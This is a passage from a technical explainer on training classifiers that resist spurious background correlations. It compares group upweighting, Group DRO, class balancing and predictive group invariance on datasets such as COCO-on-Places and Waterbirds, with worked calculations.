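$$w_g = \frac{1}{n_g^{\gamma}}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\bar{\mathcal L}_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, the total loss becomes

$$\sum_g n_g^{1-\gamma}\,\bar{\mathcal L}_g$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ERM. With $\gamma = 1$ every group has the same influence on training, whatever its size. With $\gamma$ above 1, the smaller group has more influence than the larger one.

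One class of COCO-on-Places has 640 majority images and 160 minority images, so a minority image weighs $(640/160)^\gamma = 4^\gamma$ times as much as a majority image (all values computed):

| $\gamma$ | Weight of a minority image relative to a majority image | Minority share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 80% |
| 3 | 64 | 94% |

Shrestha and colleagues tried the four values of $\gamma$ above zero and chose $\gamma = 1$ for COCO-on-Places and Biased Action Recognition, and $\gamma = 2$ for Biased MNIST.

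Ahmed and colleagues leave the minority weight at 1 and scale the majority losses down by $1/(\lambda + 1)$. Setting $\lambda = 3$ gives the same 4:1 ratio as $\gamma = 1$, and $\lambda = 15$ gives 16:1. But they didn't derive $\lambda$ from the group sizes. They searched 17 values from 0.0001 to 100,000, so the majority weight ranged from almost 1 to almost zero. On the COCO datasets, where training lasts 200 epochs, they also raised $\lambda$ linearly over 1, 10 or 200 epochs. In preliminary experiments this version did significantly better than showing the minority images more often or setting the weights from the group sizes.

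The weights raise the lowest average loss that a rule based only on the background can reach. On COCO-on-Places, this limit is about 0.44 under ERM. With $\gamma = 1$, half of the weight falls on the minority images, and the limit rises to about $0.5 \times 2.20 = 1.10$ (computed). Training therefore pushes the network more strongly to learn what a hull looks like.

The mixed rule (beaches where present, hulls otherwise), however, can bring the loss on every training image close to zero, and multiplying a loss that small by 4 or 16 changes very little. The training set also contains no boats in canyons, so upweighting cannot provide that counterexample.

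When the minority weight is so large that the majority weight approaches zero, training resembles ERM on the 160 minority images of each class. All nine classes share the same four scene types in those images, so the background no longer predicts the label, and learning to recognize beaches does little to reduce the training loss. However, the network then has to learn each object from a fifth of the images.

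### Why weights fade

For an image that the network classifies correctly with a large margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ is almost exactly $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting $\ln w$ from the margin. For $w = 4$ that is 1.39. This matters a lot while margins are around 2, but hardly at all once they reach 20. And if the network can fit the whole training set, nothing in the cross-entropy loss stops the margins from growing. The weighted and unweighted losses both approach zero.

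Two images and one feature are enough to show what happens to the decision boundary. Put a minority image with label −1 and weight $w$ at $x = -1$, and a majority image with label +1 and weight 1 at $x = +1$. The logit is $ax + b$. For a given large $a$, the best $b$ balances the two losses:

$$w e^{-(a-b)} = e^{-(a+b)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln w$$

The boundary, where the logit is zero, is then at $x = \ln w/(2a)$. Without weights, it lies halfway between the images, at zero. A weight of 4 moves it away from the minority image, to 0.14 when $a = 5$ but only to 0.014 when $a = 50$ (computed). Since the gradient for $a$ shrinks like $e^{-a}$, $a$ grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so the boundary drifts back to the middle slowly.

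Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also happens in realistic networks. They started from a result by Soudry and colleagues, who had proved that linear classifiers trained with gradient descent tend towards the max-margin solution. The boundary of that solution depends on where the training examples lie, not on their weights.

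In their main experiment, they trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The 82% is raised by the fact that each "model" is a majority vote of nine networks, but the weights evidently made little difference by the end.

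The fading took far longer than fitting the training set. BERT, a language model usually fine-tuned for three or four epochs, needed more than 100 before the effect of the most extreme weightings stabilised. Many practical training runs will therefore stop while the weights still have some effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the phenomenon formally in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that, when training ends after a finite number of steps, the benefit depends on how the weights affect the margin and how well they balance the training and target distributions.

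Byrd and Lipton found two exceptions to the fading. The first was weight decay, which preserved some of the effect at a coefficient of 0.001, presumably because it stops the margins from growing forever. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalise large parameters, did not preserve the effect. The second exception was batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network. The weights still affected residual networks after 1,000 epochs, but only if the networks used batch normalisation. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this, since the logits of these networks still grew large. ResNet-18 also has batch normalisation, so the effect may not fade completely there as it did in simpler networks.

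They also removed images of one class instead of reducing their weight, and this did have a lasting effect on the predictions. The boundary still has to avoid an image however small its weight is, but deleting the image removes that constraint.

All these experiments weighted whole classes, not groups within a class. The argument about margins applies to any fixed positive weights, but the results on cats and dogs are only indirect evidence about upweighting a group such as boats on beaches.

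### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set it up as a minimisation over the parameters and a maximisation over a list of group weights $q$, which are non-negative and sum to one:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\,\bar{\mathcal L}_g(\theta)$$

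For fixed parameters, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss, so the method tries to minimise the loss of the worst group. Jumping from one group to another at every step would be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore move the weights gradually, with a step size $\eta_q$:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q \bar{\mathcal L}_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta_q \bar{\mathcal L}_h}}$$

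Training alternates between updating the group weights $q_g$ and taking an ordinary gradient step on the parameters, with each group's gradient multiplied by its $q_g$. An epoch takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

Suppose a network relies on backgrounds, with an average loss of 0.05 on the majority group and 2.20 on the minority group. Each Group DRO update multiplies the ratio of the minority weight to the majority weight by $e^{2.15\,\eta_q}$. Shrestha and colleagues used $\eta_q = 0.001$ for ResNet-18 on COCO-on-Places. Starting from equal weights, the minority share would reach 90% after 1,000 updates, or about nine epochs, if the losses stayed the same (computed). In practice, the minority loss falls as its weight rises, so the weight updates get smaller. Equal values of $q$ correspond to $\gamma = 1$, so Group DRO is upweighting whose strength changes with the losses.

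It also has the same weakness. Once every group's loss is close to zero, the weights stop moving, and a network that minimises the average loss has already minimised the worst group's loss as well. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA until it fitted virtually all the training images. They then repeated the experiment with much stronger weight decay, and again with only a few epochs of training. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images:

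| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, usual weight decay | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

In the first row, Group DRO raised the Waterbirds score by 16.9 points (computed) but did not improve the CelebA score. Its effect had therefore not faded completely on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the row as showing no improvement.

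In the other two rows, the network can no longer fit every training image. Under ERM, the errors fall mainly on the rare group, because it has little effect on the average loss. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, ERM fitted only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group, while Group DRO fitted 97.5%. The group weights matter again because they now affect which images the network fits. The regularisation that helps Group DRO makes ERM worse, so a comparison that regularises both equally will show a larger gain from Group DRO than one that uses the best settings for each method.

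Sagawa and colleagues also made the second kind of comparison, and included fixed upweighting. They tuned the weight decay separately for each method and stopped at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 63.7%, upweighting 88.0% and Group DRO 91.4%. On CelebA, the scores were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, a language dataset with the same kind of problem, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), and Group DRO reached 77.7%. Upweighting seemed to emphasise the rare group in MultiNLI so much that the network stopped fitting the others. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights always matches the Group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues give a small counterexample showing that this may not hold for neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

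Upweighting can therefore work very well, at least on Waterbirds and CelebA, but two differences make it risky to expect the same on COCO-on-Places. First, the minority groups in Waterbirds are land birds on water and water birds on land. These are direct counterexamples to the background rule, and the test set contains the same combinations. The COCO-on-Places training images lack such counterexamples. Second, Sagawa and colleagues raised weight decay from the standard 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, while both Ahmed and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues used 0.0005 on COCO-on-Places. That is 200 to 2,000 times weaker (computed from these coefficients), though the comparison is rough because the networks and training settings differ. If their networks fitted all 7,200 training images, upweighting may have had little further effect. It left ResNet-18's accuracy on recombined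 backgrounds almost unchanged, but the missing counterexamples would explain that equally well.

However, the effect does not always fade at such settings. On COCO-on-Colours, Ahmed and colleagues' version of group upweighting more than halved in-distribution accuracy, so the weights clearly still had an effect when training ended.

A loss that limits the margins should also preserve the effect of the weights. With spectral decoupling's logit penalty set to 0.1, an image with weight 1 settles at a margin of 1.63. If the weight multiplies only the cross-entropy, an image with weight 4 settles at 2.65 (computed), and the difference remains with more training. But the network can reach the larger margin by memorising the image.

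Memorisation is a particular problem for small groups. In the Waterbirds model with strong weight decay, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant they tuned, so that Group DRO would fit small groups more closely than large ones. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, which has far more images in its smallest group, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

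### Balancing classes is not balancing groups

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to weights over long fine-tuning runs. They balanced classes, which requires no background labels. CelebA has 5.71 times as many images of non-blond people as of blond people. Class balancing corrects that ratio but still leaves about 16 women for every man within the blond class (computed). It would have no effect on COCO-on-Places, where every class has 800 images.

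One study compared three ways to balance the classes. Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class. Upsampling draws examples from that class more often, which is equivalent on average. Subsetting removes examples from the larger class until the two are the same size. The study fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a large pretrained convolutional network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, all without early stopping. Training on CelebA ran for about three times as many steps as usual.

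On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under upweighting and upsampling collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the cause is overfitting to the smallest group in the smaller class, such as the 1,387 blond men in CelebA. On this account, the network sees the same few images so often, or with so much weight, that it memorises them, whereas in the fading that Byrd and Lipton described, the weights lose their effect. If this explanation is right, long training should harm group upweighting more than class upweighting. With $\gamma = 1$, a blond man in CelebA would weigh about 52 times as much as a dark-haired woman (computed), compared with 5.71 times under class balancing. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse, which fits the good results that Sagawa and colleagues got with group upweighting on CelebA.

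Subsetting avoided the collapse on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The difference comes from the group sizes. In Waterbirds, the larger class is land birds, and only 184 of them are on water. Cutting the class by a factor of 3.31 leaves about 56 of those (computed). In CelebA, the rare group belongs to the smaller class, so subsetting keeps all of it.

LaBonte and colleagues propose mixture balancing, which deletes some examples from the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. It gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%, after reducing the class ratio to 2:1) and CivilComments (77.6%, at 3:1). On CelebA, subsetting alone was best, at 74.1%. Idrissi and colleagues had earlier obtained good results with upsampling on these datasets, but LaBonte and colleagues point out that their study relied on extensive tuning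 with group labels.

### Weights on guessed groups

Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies upweighting to datasets without group labels. A first network trains with ERM for a few epochs, long enough to learn the easy feature. The images it misclassifies are treated as the minority group, and a second network trains on the whole dataset with extra weight on those images.

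The result depends on how many of the selected images really have unusual backgrounds. Suppose the first network flags 160 of the 800 boats, of which 80 are true minority images and 80 are difficult boats on beaches. With a weight of 4 on the flagged images, the true minority group has 31% of the total weight, compared with 50% for correct labels and 20% for no weights (computed). Most of the intended correction can therefore be lost even when 80% of the group labels are right. Ahmed and colleagues measured about the same accuracy, 80.43%, for their inferred groups on COCO-on-Places.

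Training of the first network also has to stop at the right time. Just Train Twice assumes that worst-group accuracy improves as ERM training continues, so that an early network detects minority images well. LaBonte and colleagues argue that this may hold only with suitable class balancing, since worst-group accuracy sometimes fell with more training in their experiments.

Group upweighting can fail even with correct group labels if the groups are poorly chosen. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on four datasets with different definitions of the groups, and found that some definitions made Group DRO and similar methods worse than ERM. In one dataset, the task is to classify digits as even or odd. The background is black or white, and it matches the answer for 95% of the digits in one colour and 80% of those in the other.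 A network that relies on the background will score differently on the two colours, but balancing the colours changes nothing because each already makes up half of the images. The background still matches the answer 87.5% of the time.

Alloula and colleagues suggest judging a choice of groups by how closely reweighting them can match the unbiased test distribution. On Waterbirds, the right weights can make every combination of bird and background equally common. On COCO-on-Places, no choice of groups or weights can reproduce the test set with recombined backgrounds, because the training set has no images of those combinations.

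### Too many groups

Biased MNIST does contain such combinations, but it has a separate group for each digit and set of values of the six misleading factors. With ten digits and ten values per factor, there are ten million possible groups for 50,000 images. The table shows how the images would be spread if the digits were equally common and the factors varied independently (all values computed):

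| Factors with an unusual value | Expected images | Possible groups | Images per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36,755 | 10 | 3,675 |
| One | 11,607 | 540 | 21 |
| Two | 1,527 | 12,150 | 0.13 |
| Three or more | 112 | 9,987,300 | 0.00001 |

Almost every image with two or more unusual values is alone in its group. At $\gamma = 2$, the value Shrestha and colleagues chose for this dataset, such an image gets about 13.5 million times the weight of one whose six factors all match its digit. These lone images make up about 3% of the training set and would carry about 98% of the total weight. They are useful counterexamples, but the network has only about 1,600 of them from which to learn ten digits, and it can easily memorise that many. Upweighting scored less than one point higher than ERM on the test set.

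Group DRO did much worse than ERM there. A group with only one image may have the highest loss because the digit is badly written, not because the network relies on colour or texture. The theoretical guarantee of Sagawa and colleagues also weakens as the number of groups $m$ grows. For convex losses, they prove that the error after $T$ steps is at most proportional to $m\sqrt{(c + \log m)/T}$, where $c$ is a constant. Going from two groups to 2,000, roughly the number that would contain any images here, would require at least a million times as many steps for the same guarantee (computed). Shrestha and colleagues tried lower learning rates and weight decay of up to 0.1, as Sagawa and colleagues recommend, but accuracy stayed low, which they attribute to the number of groups.

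## How predictive group invariance works

Predictive group invariance (PGI) compares the network's predictions on the majority and minority images directly. For each class, it penalises the difference between the average predictions on the two groups. If the network gives boats on beaches an average boat probability of 0.95, and boats at lighthouses only 0.50, the backgrounds probably explain the gap, because the boats themselves are much the same. Group upweighting changes how much each image counts, but it still scores the prediction on each image separately.

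### The algorithm

Ahmed and colleagues train the network as follows:

1. Train with ERM for one epoch.
2. Pause, and use the partly trained network to divide the images of each class into two groups. (With oracle groups, this step is unnecessary.)
3. Train for the remaining epochs with a penalty added to the loss.

For class $c$, let $P_c$ be the average of the network's predicted probabilities over the majority images, and $Q_c$ the average over the minority images. With nine classes, each is a list of nine numbers that sum to one. The loss is

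$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\theta, w) + \lambda \sum_c \mathrm{KL}(Q_c \,\Vert\, P_c)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual average cross-entropy, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The penalty updates only the feature extractor $\theta$. The last layer $w$, which turns features into logits, is trained on the cross-entropy alone. If the penalty also updated $w$, the network could satisfy it by shrinking $w$ towards zero, which would make every prediction uniform and the two averages equal without changing the features. Updating only $\theta$ prevents this, although $\theta$ could still shrink the features. It also means the method needs no adversary, the second network that some earlier methods train to predict an image's group from its features.

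The coefficient $\lambda$ starts near zero and rises linearly, which made training more stable. The example commands in Ahmed and colleagues' published code set its maximum to 50 for Coloured MNIST and COCO-on-Places and to 100 for COCO-on-Colours. On the two COCO datasets, $\lambda$ rises throughout the 200 epochs of training. The learning rate first drops at epoch 120, when $\lambda$ for COCO-on-Places is about 30 (computed), so the penalty is strongest when the learning rate is too low for the network to change much.

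Two implementation details affect how to read PGI's scores. First, each update uses a batch of 384 images, or about 43 per class. If the batches are random, $P_c$ is an average over about 34 images and $Q_c$ over about nine (computed), so even a network that ignores backgrounds would incur some penalty from sampling noise. Second, on Coloured MNIST and COCO-on-Colours, Ahmed and colleagues averaged the cross-entropy within each group before combining the groups. This is group upweighting with $\gamma = 1$, so PGI's scores on those two datasets reflect both methods. They found that the averaging hurt performance on COCO-on-Places and left it out there, so the scores on that dataset better isolate the penalty's effect.

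### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions over the same classes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

This is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the distribution named first supplies the weights.

Suppose there are only three classes (boat, airplane and zebra) and that, for images of boats, the average predictions are $P = (0.95, 0.03, 0.02)$ on the majority group and $Q = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10)$ on the minority group. Then

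$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P) = 0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.95} + 0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.03} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.02} \approx -0.32 + 1.04 + 0.16 = 0.88$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.50} + 0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.40} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.10} \approx 0.61 - 0.08 - 0.03 = 0.50$$

Most of the 0.88 comes from the airplane class, where the minority average is 0.40 and the majority average is only 0.03. $\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P)$ becomes very large when a class has probability under $Q$ but almost none under $P$. Ahmed and colleagues chose this direction for that reason. Early in training, the majority average tends to be correct and concentrated on one class, while the minority average is less accurate and more spread out. They want training to move the minority average away from its wrong classes and towards the majority average.

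The penalty also moves the majority average, however. The published algorithm differentiates the penalty with respect to all of $\theta$, and $\theta$ produces both averages. The table shows how a gradient step would change the logits if each group were a single image with the average prediction above (all values computed, for a step size of 1):

| Penalty | Minority logits (boat, airplane, zebra) | Majority logits (boat, airplane, zebra) |
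|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P)$ | +0.76, −0.69, −0.07 | −0.45, +0.37, +0.08 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q)$ | +0.45, −0.37, −0.08 | −0.13, +0.09, +0.04 |

In both directions, the penalty makes the network more confident about minority boats and less confident about majority boats. The chosen direction pushes minority confidence up harder than the reverse direction does, by 0.76 instead of 0.45, but it also pushes majority confidence down more than three times as hard. Cross-entropy only weakly counteracts this drop, since its upward gradient on a majority boat is $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$. So the argument for $\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P)$ would be complete only if the majority average stayed fixed during the update.

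### Why it can help without counterexamples

COCO-on-Places has no training images of boats in canyons, which limits what group upweighting can achieve. PGI has another source of information, the airplane images. In the earlier example of the mixed rule, an object adds 3 to the logit of its class and a majority scene adds 5. An airplane in a canyon then has an airplane logit of 8 and a probability of 0.997, while an airplane at a lighthouse has a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.715. The penalty for the airplane class is 1.09 (computed). Training can reduce this penalty by lowering the amount a canyon adds to the airplane logit, which also makes the model less likely to classify a boat in a canyon as an airplane.

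PGI allows any level of confidence as long as the two groups share it. Cross-entropy and group weights don't impose this condition. Both reward the network for becoming more confident about an airplane in a canyon, however it does so. Spectral decoupling discourages excess confidence, but it pushes every image towards a particular margin.

The timing of the penalty also matters. After one epoch, the network has learned much about scenes and little about objects. If it continues to rely on scenes, it becomes more confident on majority images than on minority images, and the penalty grows. Wings appear in both groups, so learning to detect them raises average confidence in both. Ahmed and colleagues expect the network, at least if it is regularised, to learn a shared feature at the same rate in both groups, which would keep the penalty small throughout training. If the penalty started only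 after ERM had fitted all the training images, it would be close to zero from the outset and would change almost nothing.

### What a zero penalty allows

The network's prediction for an image can still depend on the background when the group averages are equal. Suppose the network gives every boat on a beach a probability of 0.7 for "boat" and 0.3 for "airplane". Of every ten boats at lighthouses, it gives seven a probability of 1 for "boat" and three a probability of 1 for "airplane". Both averages are (0.7, 0.3), so the penalty is zero. But the network classifies all the boats on beaches (the majority group) correctly and only 70% of the boats at lighthouses (the minority group), and moving a particular boat from a beach to a lighthouse could change its predicted class.

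The averages can also meet at the wrong place. In the three-class example, the penalty disappears if the minority average rises to (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), but also if the majority average falls to (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). Treat every image as having its group's average prediction, and let 80% of the images belong to the majority. These are the losses with $\lambda = 1$ (all values computed):

| Outcome | Cross-entropy | KL penalty | Total |
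|---|---|---|---|
| Averages stay apart | 0.18 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Minority rises to match the majority | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Majority falls to match the minority | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The best outcome by far is for the network to become more confident on the minority images. If it cannot learn the objects well enough to do so, lowering its confidence on the majority images still gives a lower loss than leaving the gap between the groups, and this advantage grows with $\lambda$. Some majority images will then be misclassified, which may partly explain why PGI's in-distribution accuracy on COCO-on-Places was about six points below that of ERM.

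Memorisation can undermine PGI, as it can spectral decoupling and group upweighting. If a network has memorised the minority boats, both averages are close to (1, 0, 0), so the penalty is small. PGI's main protection is that the penalty starts early, before the network has memorised much.

### Matching features instead of predictions

Ahmed and colleagues compared PGI with a stricter alternative, which matches the features of the two groups instead of their average predictions. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of points. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the features of two majority images from the same class, and $b$ and $b'$ those of two minority images. Then

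$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

where the kernel $k$ is a measure of similarity that is large for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones. The result is small if images from different groups are as similar to each other as images from the same group. Ahmed and colleagues used a mixture of three Gaussian kernels with bandwidths of 1, 5 and 10, the values that an earlier paper on matching features had recommended. Sharper or flatter kernels seemed to make the results worse.

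The version in their tables, cMMD (the "c" stands for "conditional"), computes this separately for each class. A version that ignored class did significantly worse in preliminary experiments. One likely reason is that it can match the groups as a whole even if one group's boats lie where the other group's airplanes do.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions of features are identical. cMMD would therefore penalise the network that gives every majority boat a probability of 0.7 but classifies seven in ten minority boats as boats and the other three as airplanes, all with certainty, because different predictions require different features. cMMD also penalises background information in the features that the last layer does not use, whereas PGI does not penalise a feature that detects beaches as long as it does not affect the average prediction.

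Stricter matching leaves the network fewer easy ways to reduce the penalty, but it may also force the network to discard harmless information. cMMD still doesn't guarantee that each image keeps its prediction when its background changes, since two groups can have the same distribution of features even if changing the background would change the features of individual boats. With inferred groups on COCO-on-Places, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on recombined backgrounds.

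### How the groups are inferred

The division into groups in step 2 comes from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. They start from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every group. In symbols, for features $\Phi(x)$ and groups $e_1$ and $e_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2] \quad \text{for all } h$$

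IRM enforces this with a penalty. It multiplies all the logits by a number $\mu$ and measures how fast each group's loss changes as $\mu$ moves away from 1. If the network's features are equally reliable in both groups, the same scale is best for both and this derivative is zero in each. IRM trains the network to make the penalty small for fixed groups. Creager and colleagues instead use the penalty to find the groups, adjusting them to make it large while the network stays fixed.

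The derivative is simple for a single image. With cross-entropy loss, it is

$$g = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

the average logit under the network's own predictions minus the logit of the correct class. Suppose a beach adds 5 to the boat logit and the other eight logits are zero. Then $g = -0.26$, and more confidence would reduce the loss. Now take a boat in front of a kasbah. If the network mistakes the sandy walls for a desert and gives "zebra" a logit of 5, then $g = +4.74$, and more confidence would make the loss much worse (both values computed).

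The total of $g$ over all the images doesn't depend on how one divides them into two groups. So if the penalty is the sum of the squares of the two groups' totals, it is largest when one group has all the positive values and the other has all the negative ones. The method therefore separates images on which the network's current way of predicting works from images on which it fails.

That division matches the backgrounds only if the network relies on backgrounds. Proposition 1 of Creager and colleagues covers the ideal case, in which the network relies only on the misleading feature. The split that most violates the IRM condition then puts images where this feature agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. There is no such guarantee if the network uses both object and background, although the method still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18% over ERM. An image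 whose logits are all equal has $g = 0$ and could go into either group. After one epoch on COCO-on-Places, many images of boats at lighthouses may have equal logits.

Inferred groups can work better than given ones. In the two-colour version of Coloured MNIST, the two training sets differ by only ten percentage points in how often colour matches the label. A perfect inferred split would put all the matching images in one group and all the others in the second. Creager and colleagues found that inferred groups improved IRM's test accuracy. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) applied the same procedure to continual learning, where the network is trained on one set after another. When only one of the sets was available, inferring groups within it raised all four accuracies in the comparison, by 0.5 to 4.3 points (computed). The smallest gain was well within the variation between runs.

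Creager and colleagues gave each training image its own adjustable probability of belonging to each group. Ahmed and colleagues instead used small networks that work from the features of the partly trained classifier. Each network has three hidden layers, of 64, 32 and 16 units, and trains for 100 iterations. The networks needed heavy regularisation because they would otherwise memorise which images were difficult, and would then put a difficult image of a boat on a beach in the minority group. Ahmed and colleagues also tried clustering the images by their loss, which did worse, perhaps because the loss shows that an image is difficult but not why.

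The procedure did use some group labels. Ahmed and colleagues designed the small network on Coloured MNIST using the true groups of 20 validation images per class, or 180 images in total (computed). They also used small validation sets like this to tune the strength of the IRM penalty for each dataset. They suggest it could be tuned by classification accuracy instead, but did not test this.

The inferred groups were right for 97% of images on Coloured MNIST, 98% on COCO-on-Colours and 80% on COCO-on-Places. To see what 80% could mean for the penalty, take the earlier case in which half of the 160 images in a class's inferred minority group really belong to the majority. In the three-class example, if the wrongly grouped images are otherwise typical of their true groups, the two averages become

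$$P' = (0.894, 0.076, 0.030), \qquad Q' = (0.725, 0.215, 0.060)$$

and $\mathrm{KL}(Q' \Vert P')$ is 0.11, an eighth of the original 0.88 (computed). A larger $\lambda$ can make up for some of this. The mixed averages are still equal only when the true ones are, so random errors weaken the penalty without changing what satisfies it. Errors that depend on how difficult an image is are worse, because the penalty then also pushes the network to be equally confident about easy and difficult boats. With oracle groups, PGI's accuracy on recombined backgrounds was 6.4 points higher (computed), so the quality of the groups clearly matters.

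### When both groups have a misleading background

The choice of $\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P)$ assumes that the majority group is easy and the minority group is not. This assumption did not fit the datasets in *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), which proposes a different method for groups of unequal difficulty and includes PGI as a baseline. Every group in those datasets contains a bias, so every group is easy in the sense that Ahmed and colleagues intended, and the paper calls the right direction for the KL divergence "unclear". It used the majority average as $P$, on the grounds that ERM tends to learn the majority's bias.

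Its version of Coloured MNIST shows the difficulty. Most digits of one class are red and most of the other are blue, and the minority group has the colours reversed. A network that relies on colour classifies the majority correctly and the minority incorrectly, with high confidence in both cases. Suppose the average prediction is $P = (0.98, 0.02)$ for the majority and $Q = (0.02, 0.98)$ for the minority. The divergence is then 3.74 in both directions. Treating each group as a single image again, a gradient step of size 1 on $\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P)$ moves the majority logits by 0.96 and the minority logits by only 0.15, and reversing the direction swaps these two figures (all values computed). A penalty of $\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P)$ therefore mainly pulls the majority towards the minority's wrong answers. Only the cross-entropy distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and in this dataset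 it does so mainly through the majority, which outnumbers the minority by 1,000 to 1.

*Focus on the Common Good* used the true group labels for PGI, which should help it, but tried no $\lambda$ above 1. Ahmed and colleagues searched values up to 100,000, and their example commands use 50 and 100. The best value depends on the dataset and on how the code scales the penalty, but the narrow range may have made PGI look weaker than it is.

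### Two conditions on the groups

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that a set of groups must meet for any method of this kind to work.

The first requirement, "falsity exposure", applies to any function $h$ of the misleading features, such as "the digit is red". If $h$ predicts the label equally well in every group, then it must not predict the label at all. Otherwise a network can use $h$ and still behave identically across the groups. The paper's Theorem 4.2 shows that if this requirement is not met, the best predictor under the IRM condition would use $h$, and would fail once the relationship between $h$ and the label changed.

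A split into majority and minority can violate this condition when there are two misleading features. Chen and colleagues built a dataset called Patched-Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour matches its label 90% of the time and the position of a small black patch matches it 70% of the time. A network trained with ERM relies mostly on colour, so the inferred groups separate digits whose colour matches the label from the rest. But the patch matches the label for 70% of the digits in each group. A classifier that used only the patch would have the same average prediction for each class in both groups, so it would also satisfy PGI.

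COCO-on-Places has a single misleading factor, the scene, so this problem should not arise there. The Coloured MNIST of Ahmed and colleagues has the same structure, and Chen and colleagues count it among the datasets that meet both conditions. Biased MNIST, however, has six misleading factors, and a split based on digit size alone would leave the colour of the digit equally predictive in both groups.

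The other condition, "label balance", requires the classes to occur in the same proportions in every group. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, one inferred group had 2.87 examples of label 0 for each example of label 1, while the other had 0.17. By Bayes' rule, two pairs with the same relevant features, one from each group, therefore have odds of being label 0 that differ by a factor of about 17 (2.87 / 0.17). The IRM condition requires those odds to be equal, so it rules out the desired classifier, which uses only the meaning of the sentences.

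This second argument doesn't directly apply to PGI or cMMD, because IRM compares labels among images with the same features, while PGI and cMMD compare predictions or features among images with the same label. If the background is independent of the object within each class, a classifier that ignores backgrounds satisfies PGI whatever the class proportions. Chen and colleagues leave how their conditions affect this kind of invariance to further research.

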